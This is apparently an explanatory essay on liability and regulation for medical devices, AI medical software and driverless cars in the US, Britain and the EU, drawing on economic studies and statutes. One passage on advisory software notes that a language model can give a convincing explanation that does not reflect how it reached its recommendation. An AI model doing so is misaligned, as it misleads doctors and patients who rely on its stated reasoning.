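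Rogers addresses this problem with other evidence. Reports from hospitals and other sources also declined, as did reports per procedure where he could count procedures. Recalls of the deregulated devices fell below those of the comparison group about seven years later, eventually by roughly half. Together, these findings make a real improvement fairly likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Rogers attributes the improvement to liability. In the 1990s FDA clearance often gave a Class II manufacturer a compliance defence, which it lost when the device moved to Class I. In his model, losing the defence leads a company to do more safety work if the FDA's requirement was low. The move from Class III to II left the defence in place, so the model predicts no similar improvement there.

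He tests this in two ways.

- Larger companies should respond more, because small ones are partly judgment-proof. Among the largest third of listed companies, the chance of a safety-related patent rose by more than 150%. The fall in serious events was weaker among the smallest third. After deregulation, a sharply larger share of lawsuits against small companies ended in bankruptcy.
- In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 further types from Class II to Class I. Most of them had no legal protection to lose, because of *Lohr*. If competition or innovation had caused the earlier improvement, it should have happened again. Rogers found no significant change in serious events, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years.

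The 2015 comparison is the more persuasive test, but the contrast in liability between deregulated and other devices may have been brief, especially for those deregulated in 1998. *Lohr* weakened the protection of Class II devices generally in 1996, so companies whose devices stayed in Class II soon lost much of the same defence.

Even without the liability explanation, the 2015 result suggests that the equivalence review had been preventing few serious accidents with the more than 200 device types involved, because dropping the review had no detectable effect on safety. But the FDA had picked these types as low-risk, so the result is weak evidence about Class II devices in general.

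### A lawsuit against the supplier

Liability seems to have done some good in Rogers's study because it fell on companies that could redesign their products. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) covers a case where liability fell on a supplier that could not do so.

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American producer of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Each device contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from jaw implants. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40m. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits.

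The law favored DuPont, since a maker of raw materials is generally not liable for someone else's design. But winning lawsuits still cost far too much for such a small market. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to customers that it would no longer sell materials for permanent implants (Galasso and Luo reprint the letter). Other suppliers also left. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits.

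Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. A supplier sells to implant makers at price p, and the share of them willing to buy is 1 − p. Production costs nothing, but each unit sold brings an expected liability cost of l. The supplier therefore chooses p to maximise

(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2. With no liability, the price is 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. When l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. When l reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover the risk, and the supplier leaves the market. If the supplier earns most of its money in other markets, it has as much reason as before to develop new polymers.

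The data fit the model. Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not drive the result. After 1990, implant patenting was 36% lower than expected from the trend in other devices. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by about half. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not decline.

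Implant patenting by American companies fell even relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers abroad. This suggests that the supply of materials caused the decline. Patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued could also have reduced patenting, but both should have affected foreign companies selling in America too.

Congress exempted suppliers from this liability in 1998, provided they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1bn a year or more, but they did not subtract the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused.

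### Lawsuits against the manufacturer

Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a smaller effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar lawsuits. Its data cover 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and include about 215,000 individual cases against 16 of them.

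In the device categories where these companies were sued at some point, they had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in a given year without active litigation. During litigation, the chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The decline began soon after the lawsuits started and lasted until they ended, typically after about seven years. New products returned to their earlier rate from around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

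Competitors in the same category also slowed down, by about half as much. The effect did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones. A company facing lawsuits over one type of hip implant, for example, kept introducing other types as before. Its patenting did not slow down either.

Part of the delay seems to come from legal strategy. A plaintiff may use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective, and the rules on this differ between states. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that this was a real concern. If it explains much of the delay, the fear of liability can keep a worse product on the market longer.

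Devices introduced during litigation were nevertheless safer on the available measures. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems later reported with them, and the share was smaller still for devices introduced after the lawsuits ended. Companies also shifted their patenting towards safety during the litigation. The study has no data on how often doctors used each device, so it can't measure the risk per patient. This makes the evidence on safety weaker than the evidence on delay.

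Lawsuits are not random, and a device category already in trouble might have had fewer new products even without them. Galasso and Luo address this by using the 2008 *Riegel* ruling, after which lawsuits against devices with premarket approval fell relative to lawsuits against the riskiest Class II devices. When they used only the variation in litigation that came from the ruling, they again found that litigation reduced new products.

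The study also used a little-known FDA program. From 1999 to 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 device types file some accident reports in summary form. It received 5.8 million reports this way and did not publish them. Published reports made lawsuits more likely, but the unpublished ones did not. The chance that a company has to pay for harm it caused evidently depends on whether a patient's lawyer can find similar cases.

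### How liability can both slow and improve products

These results can be reconciled because the same kind of liability can drive one company out of a market and make another more careful. In an invented example, a plastics company makes $5,000 a year from implant makers and expects $1m in legal costs. It has no way to make the implant safer, so it stops selling to them. An implant maker earns $20m a year and expects $5m in damages, which a $2m redesign would reduce to $1m, so it has good reason to do the redesign and stay in business.

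The effect of liability also depends on timing. The possibility of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to invest in safety before anything goes wrong, but once a lawsuit begins, it uses up money and managers' attention and makes redesign legally awkward. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore (1993), who found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. This was only a correlation, but it fits the view that expected liability encourages research even if actual litigation delays products.

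Research and product launches can therefore move in opposite directions. A company that is being sued may patent a safer design but wait years to sell it. Liability would then appear to increase innovation as measured by patents but reduce it as measured by new products.

### AI devices and the equivalence route

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the equivalence route, which requires a company to show that its software is as safe and effective as an older product. That product may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one. To show equivalence, companies usually test the software on stored scans or records. They rarely have to show that patients do better when doctors use it.

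The route affects how companies describe their software. Suppose a program can find a blocked artery in a brain scan. If the company says the program makes the diagnosis, there may be no older product to compare it with. If the company says the program only moves urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list, it can point to triage software the FDA has already cleared, even if the model is identical. Boeing had a similar incentive to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, though for triage software the narrower description also limits what hospitals are supposed to use it for.

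The first company with a new kind of AI device pays for the De Novo procedure, and its competitors can then claim equivalence to its product. A start-up may therefore do better to wait for another company to go first. This could slow the most original products and encourage many similar ones.

Because most AI devices come through this route, their makers are generally exposed to lawsuits. Rogers found improvements in safety under this arrangement, but in practice the exposure of AI device makers depends on whether patients can tell that the software harmed them.

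### Frozen models and planned updates

A device maker normally must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This gives AI companies a reason to freeze a model after clearance, even when they have the data to improve it.

In a hypothetical example, a triage program checks 20,000 patients a year who have a blocked artery and misses 10% of them. The company retrains it, and the new version misses 8%. If a review delays the new version by five months, the old one misses about 167 more patients than the new one would have. But if retraining had raised the miss rate to 12% without the company noticing, and the review caught the mistake, the same delay would have prevented about 167 misses.

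The FDA's predetermined change control plan lets a company use its original application to get permission for future changes to a device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that this is particularly useful for devices meant to evolve. The agency published its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final text covers AI in general, while the draft covered only machine learning.

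A plan has three parts:

1. The company describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It sets out how it will make and test them, including where the data will come from, what score the new version must reach and how users will learn about the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

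If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any version that follows it and passes the tests. A change outside the plan, such as a new medical purpose, still needs the usual review.

The plan makes regular updates cheaper only if the company can foresee them. It suits a model retrained every few months better than one that keeps learning from each patient, because the maker has to test a fixed version before release. The regulator also focuses less on the model and more on the test it must pass. If the test images come from a few large hospitals, a new version can pass and still do worse in a small clinic with older scanners.

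Liability may push companies back towards frozen models. Retraining is a kind of redesign, and a company being sued over one version might worry that improving it will look like an admission of fault. Galasso and Luo's result suggests that this could delay updates during a lawsuit even when the FDA has already allowed them. Seven years is a long time in the life of an implant, and AI models go out of date much faster.

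For the few AI devices with premarket approval, it is unclear whether *Riegel* protects new versions made under a change plan. The ruling protects features that the FDA has reviewed, but under a change plan the FDA has reviewed the procedure for producing a new version, not the version itself. A court could treat the new version as approved because the company followed the plan, or could decide that the FDA had never reviewed the design that hurt the patient. The second decision would give companies a reason to keep the version that the FDA had reviewed.

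### Software that only advises

A company can also try to stay outside device regulation. In 2016 Congress decided that some software that advises doctors is not a medical device at all. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
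- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The 2022 version treated a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is medically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

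A program that reads a patient's record and recommends one antibiotic, with its reasons, could therefore reach doctors without FDA review. A program that looks for tumours in a scan still needs review, even if its maker calls it an assistant. The rule affects what companies build as well as how they describe it, because two equally risky programs can face very different costs if one uses text and the other uses images.

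The fourth condition encourages companies to show doctors why the software reached its answer. This is useful if the explanation is accurate and the doctor has time to check it. A language model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it arrived at the recommendation, and a doctor with 40 patients to see may accept it without checking. Much like a Tesla driver, the doctor is then legally responsible for supervising a system that is usually right.

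A company that stays outside device regulation also avoids the duty, which device makers have, to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. If leaving accident reports unpublished leads to fewer lawsuits, not filing them presumably does too. The company gives up any protection that FDA approval might have brought, but few AI devices had that protection.

### Early recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no record of clinical validation (testing on patients or patient data).

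A recall can happen without anyone being hurt or the product leaving the market, and for software it may mean an update. The overall share of recalled devices, about 6%, is therefore hard to interpret. The early timing of the recalls is more worrying, because a clinical test before launch might have caught a diagnostic error that appears within months.

Companies listed on the stock market made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors leads to earlier launches. Listed companies probably also have more customers, so there are more chances for someone to notice a fault. The result does not directly conflict with Rogers's findings, although it fits poorly with a simple reading of them, in which larger companies are more careful because they have more to lose. Rogers measured how companies changed after losing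 a legal defence, while the recall study compares different companies at one time.

The study can't show that clinical validation would have prevented the recalls, since companies that validate their products may differ in other ways. But it suggests that the equivalence route lets through faults that companies had not found despite the FDA's review and the threat of lawsuits.

### From contact lenses to learning software

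Rogers's findings on market entry probably apply best to AI. The companies with the least FDA experience gained most when the agency relaxed its rules, and many AI developers have never dealt with the FDA. A lighter approval process would probably bring more of them into medicine.

The safety findings carry over less well because they come from established device types. Rogers finds that reclassification has better safety outcomes for older technologies. He estimates that the effect turns from harmful to beneficial when the technology is about 30 years old for a move from Class III to II, and about 63 years old for a move from Class II to I. These thresholds are rough, but the pattern makes sense because after decades of use, manufacturers and regulators know how a device fails and can write standards to prevent it.

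However, the age of a device type is a poor guide to how much experience people have with the AI inside it. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms has been on the American market since 1998, and the FDA moved it from Class III to Class II in 2020. By then, neural networks were replacing the older programs, which had looked for features that engineers specified. Even a single model's record can go out of date when its maker retrains it or a hospital buys different scanners.

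Companies that supply general-purpose AI models to medical start-ups are in much the same position as the material suppliers in the implant study. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw, because harms are hard to predict and many of the companies building products are small. A large model developer that earns 1% of its revenue from medicine could respond to a wave of lawsuits as DuPont did, by forbidding medical use. But a model developer has more influence over the final product than a polymer maker does. It can test its model on medical questions and fix some of the errors, and a complete exemption like the one Congress gave material suppliers in 1998 would remove a useful incentive to do so.

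Rogers's liability explanation faces a larger obstacle. A patient whose implant breaks knows that something went wrong and usually which company made it, but patients can seldom prove that software was to blame for a missed tumour. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would press them to be careful. An insurer that receives few claims about diagnostic software would have little reason to press its maker. For insurance to work as Rogers suggests, hospitals would first have to compare the program's answers with patients' later diagnoses and publish the results.

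## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and economists' proposals for driverless-car liability

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government assesses how well a car drives before allowing it to drive itself, and a named company is responsible for its driving afterwards. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays the people the car injures. Economists have proposed other ways to divide the cost of driverless crashes, and the two Acts include parts of several of these proposals.

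### Authorising the driving

Under the 2024 Act, the transport secretary can authorise a single car or a whole type if it passes a "self-driving test". The car must be able to travel safely and legally in stated places and conditions, without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. A car that fails the test for city streets might still pass it for dry motorways.

The minister must judge safety against a statement of principles, and cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved that statement. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) call the first aim a "safety ambition", so it is more a goal for the regulator than a number a car must reach.

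The standard is still higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careless driving makes up a fifth of all miles but causes half of all crashes. Careful drivers then crash 37.5% less often per mile than average. A car that crashed 20% less often than average would make the roads safer if it replaced typical drivers, but it would not meet the standard.

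Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing. The financial condition is a loose version of the minimum asset requirement that Shavell warned could shut out start-ups. If the car can travel with nobody in charge, the Act also provides for a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. Outside this scheme, running a car with nobody in a position to control it is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

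### The person in the seat

Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but does not have to watch the road. While the car drives itself, this person is not criminally liable for how it drives. They are still legally the driver for other purposes, so they can be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed.

The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and they fail to do so in time. A carmaker could abuse this by having the car hand back control just before a crash. The Act therefore requires the minister to set rules for these "transition demands". The person must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if nobody responds.

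These protections do not cover the driver of a car like George McGee's Tesla in Florida, because Autopilot needed someone to watch the road and so could not have passed the self-driving test. But the Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself. Company directors can also be guilty, even through neglect, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Tesla's old claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons would be hard to defend under this rule.

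### Candour, fines and suspension

A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to give safety information that the rules or a formal notice require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned about. Because a company cannot go to prison, the Act also makes individuals liable. The rules can require a company to nominate a person responsible for its information, who is also guilty of the company's offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consented to the offence are guilty as well.

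This changes the calculation for staff who decide what to report, compared with Cruise, where the penalties fell on the company. The British Act might have done less at Boeing, where staff kept a bad simulator result from the regulator, because its duty to volunteer information covers only what the rules or a notice ask for. It would more easily cover Boeing's description of MCAS as part of an older system, since a technically accurate statement can still be misleading.

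The minister also has milder tools, which do not need a criminal court:

- A compliance notice orders the company to take steps against a repeat.
- A redress notice orders it to make up for loss, damage or even "annoyance" to road users.
- A monetary penalty goes to the government. Regulations will set the maximum, which can depend on turnover.

A single traffic infraction is enough for any of these measures, though a redress notice also requires that someone suffered from it. An infraction is anything that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a human had done it. One infraction is also a legal ground for suspending or withdrawing the authorisation, although a tribunal can overturn an unreasonable decision. In an emergency, the minister can suspend the authorisation first and hear the company afterwards.

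### One crash under both Acts

Suppose a car authorised to drive itself in Bristol turns across a cyclist's path one evening and breaks her leg. Her losses come to £200,000, but a court would reduce her damages by a quarter because she had no lights. The crash also injures the neck of the man in the driver's seat, who was reading, as he was entitled to.

1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. She does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. She receives £150,000.
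2. The man claims from the same insurer. For ordinary cars, insurers have no obligation to pay injured drivers, as the law firm Browne Jacobson notes in *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, but the 2018 Act covers a person who properly handed control to the car. He would get nothing if the crash had been wholly due to his negligence in switching the system on where he shouldn't have.
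3. The insurer turns to the carmaker. It can recover only if the carmaker would have been liable to the cyclist herself, so at this stage somebody does have to prove a defect or negligence.
4. Prosecutors cannot charge the man with careless driving. The minister can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation if the turn was an infraction. If staff had left tests with unlit cyclists out of a required report, those responsible could face the 14-year maximum.

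If the man had installed software that his policy prohibited, and this caused the crash, the insurer would still pay the cyclist but could recover the money from the man and refuse his own claim. The same would apply if he had skipped an update that he should have known was critical to safety.

Paying the victim first separates the victim's compensation from the carmaker's liability, which American lawsuits decide together. The cyclist is likely to be compensated, but whether the carmaker pays depends on what the insurer can prove. An insurer is better placed than a cyclist to prove a defect because it has lawyers and sees many crashes of the same model, and the 2024 Act allows rules that make companies share data with insurers. Even so, it would not spend £300,000 proving a software defect to recover £150,000 unless it expected to use the same proof in other cases. When the insurer recovers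 nothing, policyholders bear the cost through their premiums, and the carmaker is affected only if insurers charge more for models that crash more.

### Pilots with a driver still in the seat

When the 2024 Act passed, the Department for Transport said self-driving vehicles could be on British roads by 2026. As of June 2025, ministers planned to pilot driverless taxi and bus services in spring 2026 and to have the whole Act in operation from the second half of 2027.

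The permit route for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, instead licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, Ingham (2026) reported that August in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. Uber and the British company Wayve launched the service in early September with a driver ready to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving* (2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that a private hire licence requires that driver and that the driverless route was still unused at the time.

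The choice also determines who pays. Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. Someone does need to monitor these London cars, so a pedestrian hit by one has to rely on the ordinary law of fault and blame the human driver, much as in Miami.

A driverless permit needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. If the authority does not answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, it is treated as having consented. A city can therefore refuse a permit but cannot hold it up by not answering, which limits the kind of delay that Zoox faced in the United States.

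### Shavell's proposal to pay the state

Insurer-first payment is a form of strict liability, because nobody has to show carelessness. Many legal scholars want carmakers to be strictly liable for driverless crashes too. Shavell argues that when two driverless cars collide, the usual kind of strict liability may do no more for safety than no liability.

In his example, A and B each suffer $25,000 of harm in a collision, so the crash costs society $50,000. Without liability, each bears their own $25,000. Under strict liability, they pay each other $25,000, which leaves each still $25,000 worse off. The payments cancel out, so neither person has a reason to consider the other's harm.

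This affects which car A buys. In Shavell's example, which uses high numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, A and B come close enough to collide 50 times a year, with a 0.3% chance of a crash each time. For an extra $1,000, A could buy a safer car that cuts the chance to 0.25%. That would prevent 0.025 crashes a year, which is worth $1,250 to society but only $625 to A, so A doesn't buy the safer car.

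Shavell proposes that each side pay damages to the state rather than to the other side. A then bears its own $25,000 loss and pays the state $25,000 for B's loss, so the safer car now saves A the full $1,250.

The result is the same if carmakers pay. Each carmaker would compensate the people in the other car and recover the cost from its customers, ideally through a fee per mile. A would pay a fee based on $25,000 per crash but would no longer bear any loss personally.

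| Rule | What the $1,000 upgrade saves A | Does A buy it? | Share of the harm A considers when travelling further |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $625 | No | Half |
| Each owner compensates the other | $625 | No | Half |
| Each carmaker compensates the people in the other car | $625 | No | Half |
| Each carmaker does so only if its car was not safe enough | $4,375 | Yes | Half |
| Owners or carmakers pay the state | $1,250 | Yes | All |

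The fourth rule, a negligence rule, leads people to buy the safer car because doing so removes the whole liability fee. Like other negligence rules, it leaves people travelling too much. It also requires courts to know how safe a car should be, and Shavell doubts that they could decide, for example, whether sensors ought to detect black ice.

The comparison assumes that buyers can tell how safe each model is. If they can't, a carmaker with no liability gains nothing from the upgrade, while one that must pay for harm to the other car saves $625, whether the money goes to the victim or the state. Ordinary strict liability is then better than no liability, and paying the state no longer leads to a better choice of car than paying the victim, though it can still discourage excessive travel. To restore the full incentive, the carmaker would have to pay for the harm in both cars. Buyers' own insurers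 might also solve the problem by charging less for safer models.

The rule also depends on the two sides making their decisions separately. If two robotaxis from the same fleet collide, the company bears $50,000 of its own losses and owes the state another $50,000, for a total of twice the actual harm. Shavell acknowledges that people who made their decisions jointly would spend too much on safety. As a few companies come to own most driverless cars, the state would need to waive the payment for crashes within a fleet.

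The problem is much smaller when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. If the victim suffers all the harm, the payments do not cancel out, and a strictly liable carmaker already bears the whole loss. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's own carelessness, may work tolerably well in such cases.

Victims would rely on their own insurance, which Shavell considers cheaper than lawsuits. But they would have no reason to report the crash, and A and B would together save $50,000 by hiding it. Shavell answers that driverless cars will record everything electronically and that the state can require reports. However, the company that owes the money may also hold the recording, so the rule would need something like Britain's penalties for withholding information.

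### Making the manufacturer pay when nobody was careless

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, keep the payment going to the victim, partly so that victims still have a reason to sue. They consider a robot, such as a car or a surgical machine, with a human operator who has at least some control over it. If the operator was negligent, the operator pays. If only the victim was negligent, the victim bears the loss. If neither was, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. They call this manufacturer residual liability. (When both people were negligent, the ordinary local rule decides.)

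Guerra and colleagues reason that a court can usually find out whether an operator ignored an alert or skipped maintenance, so the threat of negligence liability is enough to make operators careful. Negligence liability has less effect on choices that a court can't easily judge, such as the manufacturer's research or how much the operator uses the robot. Those choices depend on who bears the cost of unavoidable accidents, and only one party can bear it. Guerra and colleagues choose the manufacturer because it can pass the cost on to operators through a charge for use. An operator who bore the cost would find it harder to put pressure on the manufacturer, since the quality of software is difficult to judge from outside.

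In their model, the manufacturer chooses its research spending, r, to minimise

r + (wz/r)·p·L

Here w and z are the activity levels of the operator and the victim, p reflects the chance of an accident when both are careful, and L is the loss. Doubling research spending halves the expected harm. Suppose $5m of research leaves $20m of expected harm. Then $10m leaves $10m, and $20m leaves $5m. Research and harm together total $25m, $20m and $25m, so spending $10m is best, and a manufacturer that pays for all the remaining harm chooses that amount.

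This result holds even if buyers do not understand safety. The manufacturer of a dangerous robot pays more in damages and has to charge a higher price, so buyers who only compare prices end up with the safer robot.

The rule does require courts to recognise when operators have taken care. If courts wrongly blamed careful operators for half of the accidents, the manufacturer's bill for any given design would halve. It would then do best to cut its research spending to about $7.1m, and expected harm would rise to about $14.1m. The manufacturer also has a reason to encourage such mistakes. Guerra and colleagues see an advantage in manufacturers installing recorders to prove operators' negligence, but a manufacturer could also send operators so many alerts that they would always have ignored one. The British requirements for transition demands address this problem well.

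Guerra and colleagues limit the proposal to robots with a human operator. If a car is fully automated, the proposal becomes strict liability for the manufacturer with a defence for the victim's carelessness. If both cars in a crash are fully automated, it becomes ordinary strict liability, which Shavell says makes each side consider only half the harm. The proposal therefore suits cars that still need some human input better than it suits robotaxis. As Guerra and colleagues say, no country has tried it, so the case for it is theoretical.

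### Keeping people out of safer cars

For decades, driverless cars will share the road with ordinary ones. A rule that makes driverless cars safer can still lead to more deaths if it also makes them so expensive that people keep driving ordinary ones.

De Chiara, Elizalde, Manna and colleagues (2021) model this choice in *Car Accidents in the Age of Robots*. A manufacturer invests in the safety of fully automated cars, and people decide whether to buy one. Buying one saves them the effort of driving carefully and shifts liability to the manufacturer. *Car Accidents in the Age of Robots* finds that strict liability for both human drivers and manufacturers does better than negligence, because it improves research investment and encourages people to switch to automated cars. It also recommends that users of automated cars pay a third party after an accident, which would discourage excessive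 travel much as Shavell's payment to the state would.

An invented example shows why the rule for human drivers matters. A careful driver in an ordinary car causes £600 of expected harm to others each year, and an automated car would cause £200. The automated car costs £300 a year more to make and run. Switching would prevent £400 of expected harm for £300, so it is worthwhile even without counting the time the driver saves.

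| Rule for human drivers | Rule for automated cars | Yearly cost of driving | Yearly cost of automation | Does the driver switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | £600 | £500 | Yes |
| Negligence | Negligence | £0 | £300 | No |
| Negligence | Strict liability | £0 | £500 | No |

Under negligence, a careful driver owes no damages, so switching to a driverless car doesn't reduce their liability. The rule in the last row discourages adoption most. If a million drivers stayed in ordinary cars for this reason, the extra harm would be £400m a year. Making carmakers strictly liable could then cause more harm on the road than it prevented, unless it led them to make much safer cars.

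The same problem affects Shavell's rule if it covers only driverless cars. Suppose a driverless car has 0.15 crashes a year and an ordinary car has 0.25, and each crash does $25,000 of harm to each side. The driverless car's owner would bear $7,500 a year, including the payments to the state. A careful driver of the ordinary car, liable only for negligence, would bear $6,250, even though the ordinary car causes $5,000 more total harm a year. Shavell notes that the rule could cover every kind of road user, which would remove this distortion. But ordinary drivers would then have to pay for crashes that were not their fault, and a government seems very unlikely to require that.

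The table's £0 exaggerates the problem because not all drivers are careful. The Department for Transport says human error contributes to 88% of road collisions. If ordinary drivers or their insurers had to pay for 88% of the £600, driving would cost £528, and switching to an automated car would again be cheaper. The less often courts find human drivers at fault, the more a strict rule that applies only to automated cars discourages people from buying them.

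### What Britain has in common with each proposal

Britain's rules are close to the last row of the table. An automated car's insurer pays without proof of fault, while a person hit by an ordinary car generally has to show that its driver was careless. By De Chiara and colleagues' reasoning, this difference slows the adoption of automated cars, though perhaps only slightly if courts blame human drivers for most crashes. The "careful and competent" standard could matter more, because it can keep a moderately safer car off the road altogether.

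Britain's division of blame looks most like manufacturer residual liability. The person in the seat pays for accidents caused by tampering with the software, and the victim's carelessness reduces the award. But the insurer, not the carmaker, covers accidents that were nobody's fault, and the carmaker reimburses it only if the law already made the carmaker liable. The owner of a private car therefore pays, through premiums, for accidents without negligence or a provable defect, an arrangement that Guerra and colleagues consider worse for research. The difference between owner and manufacturer liability largely disappears when a robotaxi company builds, owns and insures its own fleet.

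British law departs furthest from Shavell's proposal in paying the money to victims. But the payments he describes would not cancel out in every British crash. If one driverless car hits another waiting at a red light, the moving car's insurer must pay for the injuries in both cars, and so bears nearly the whole loss. The problem remains when both cars contributed to the crash and their insurers share the bill.

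The fines in the 2024 Act could correct this without reducing anyone's compensation. In Shavell's example, suppose A and B compensate each other as usual and each also pays the state a $25,000 fine. Each then bears $50,000, as under his rule, and both victims are compensated. The Act does not go that far, because it allows fines only for an infraction or a broken requirement and does not tie their size to the harm. A minister who wanted to approximate Shavell's rule could still set penalties for crashes between automated cars at roughly the harm done to the other side.

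## The European Union's product liability rules for software

The European Union has changed its law on defective products of every kind, from phone apps to surgical robots, whereas Britain's two Acts apply only to vehicles. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed an error in the original text that left products released on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. No court has applied the new rules yet.

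### What counts as a product and as a defect

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for it.

Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not for lost money alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent makes a bad investment.

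The victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. Someone else's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Under these rules, a court that found Autopilot defective in the Miami case would have made Tesla liable for all $129m of the bystanders' harm, and Tesla would have had to seek the driver's share from him. The total would still have been lower than the jury's $243m, because the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

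### Updates and continued learning

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can send it updates. A manufacturer that designs a product that can learn unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

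The directive doesn't require manufacturers to supply updates, but they can be liable if they could have sent a safety update and didn't. A manufacturer might therefore limit its liability by giving up the ability to update an old product, which would leave users less safe.

A substantial modification, even one that results from an AI system's own learning, makes a product legally new. Victims normally lose their claims ten years after a product's release, and a substantial modification restarts that period. It may also bring a product released before December 2026 under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. Where safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee and changes or increases the danger. Companies therefore have a reason to describe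 many possible changes in advance, as American device makers do in the FDA's change control plans.

Under the directive, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. Manufacturers should therefore be less afraid to redesign a product during a lawsuit. That fear seems to have delayed new medical devices in the United States.

### A claim over a surgical robot

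Suppose a hospital buys a surgical robot in 2027. In spring 2028 the manufacturer updates the software that tracks tissue. A week later, the robot's arm moves too far during an operation and damages a patient's nerve, causing €400,000 of harm. The manufacturer says the surgeon positioned the robot badly.

| Issue | 1985 rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software a product? | Disputed | Yes |
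| Can the patient get the manufacturer's records? | Depends on national law | Yes, if she shows that her claim is plausible |
| Who has to prove a defect? | The patient | The patient, unless the court presumes it |
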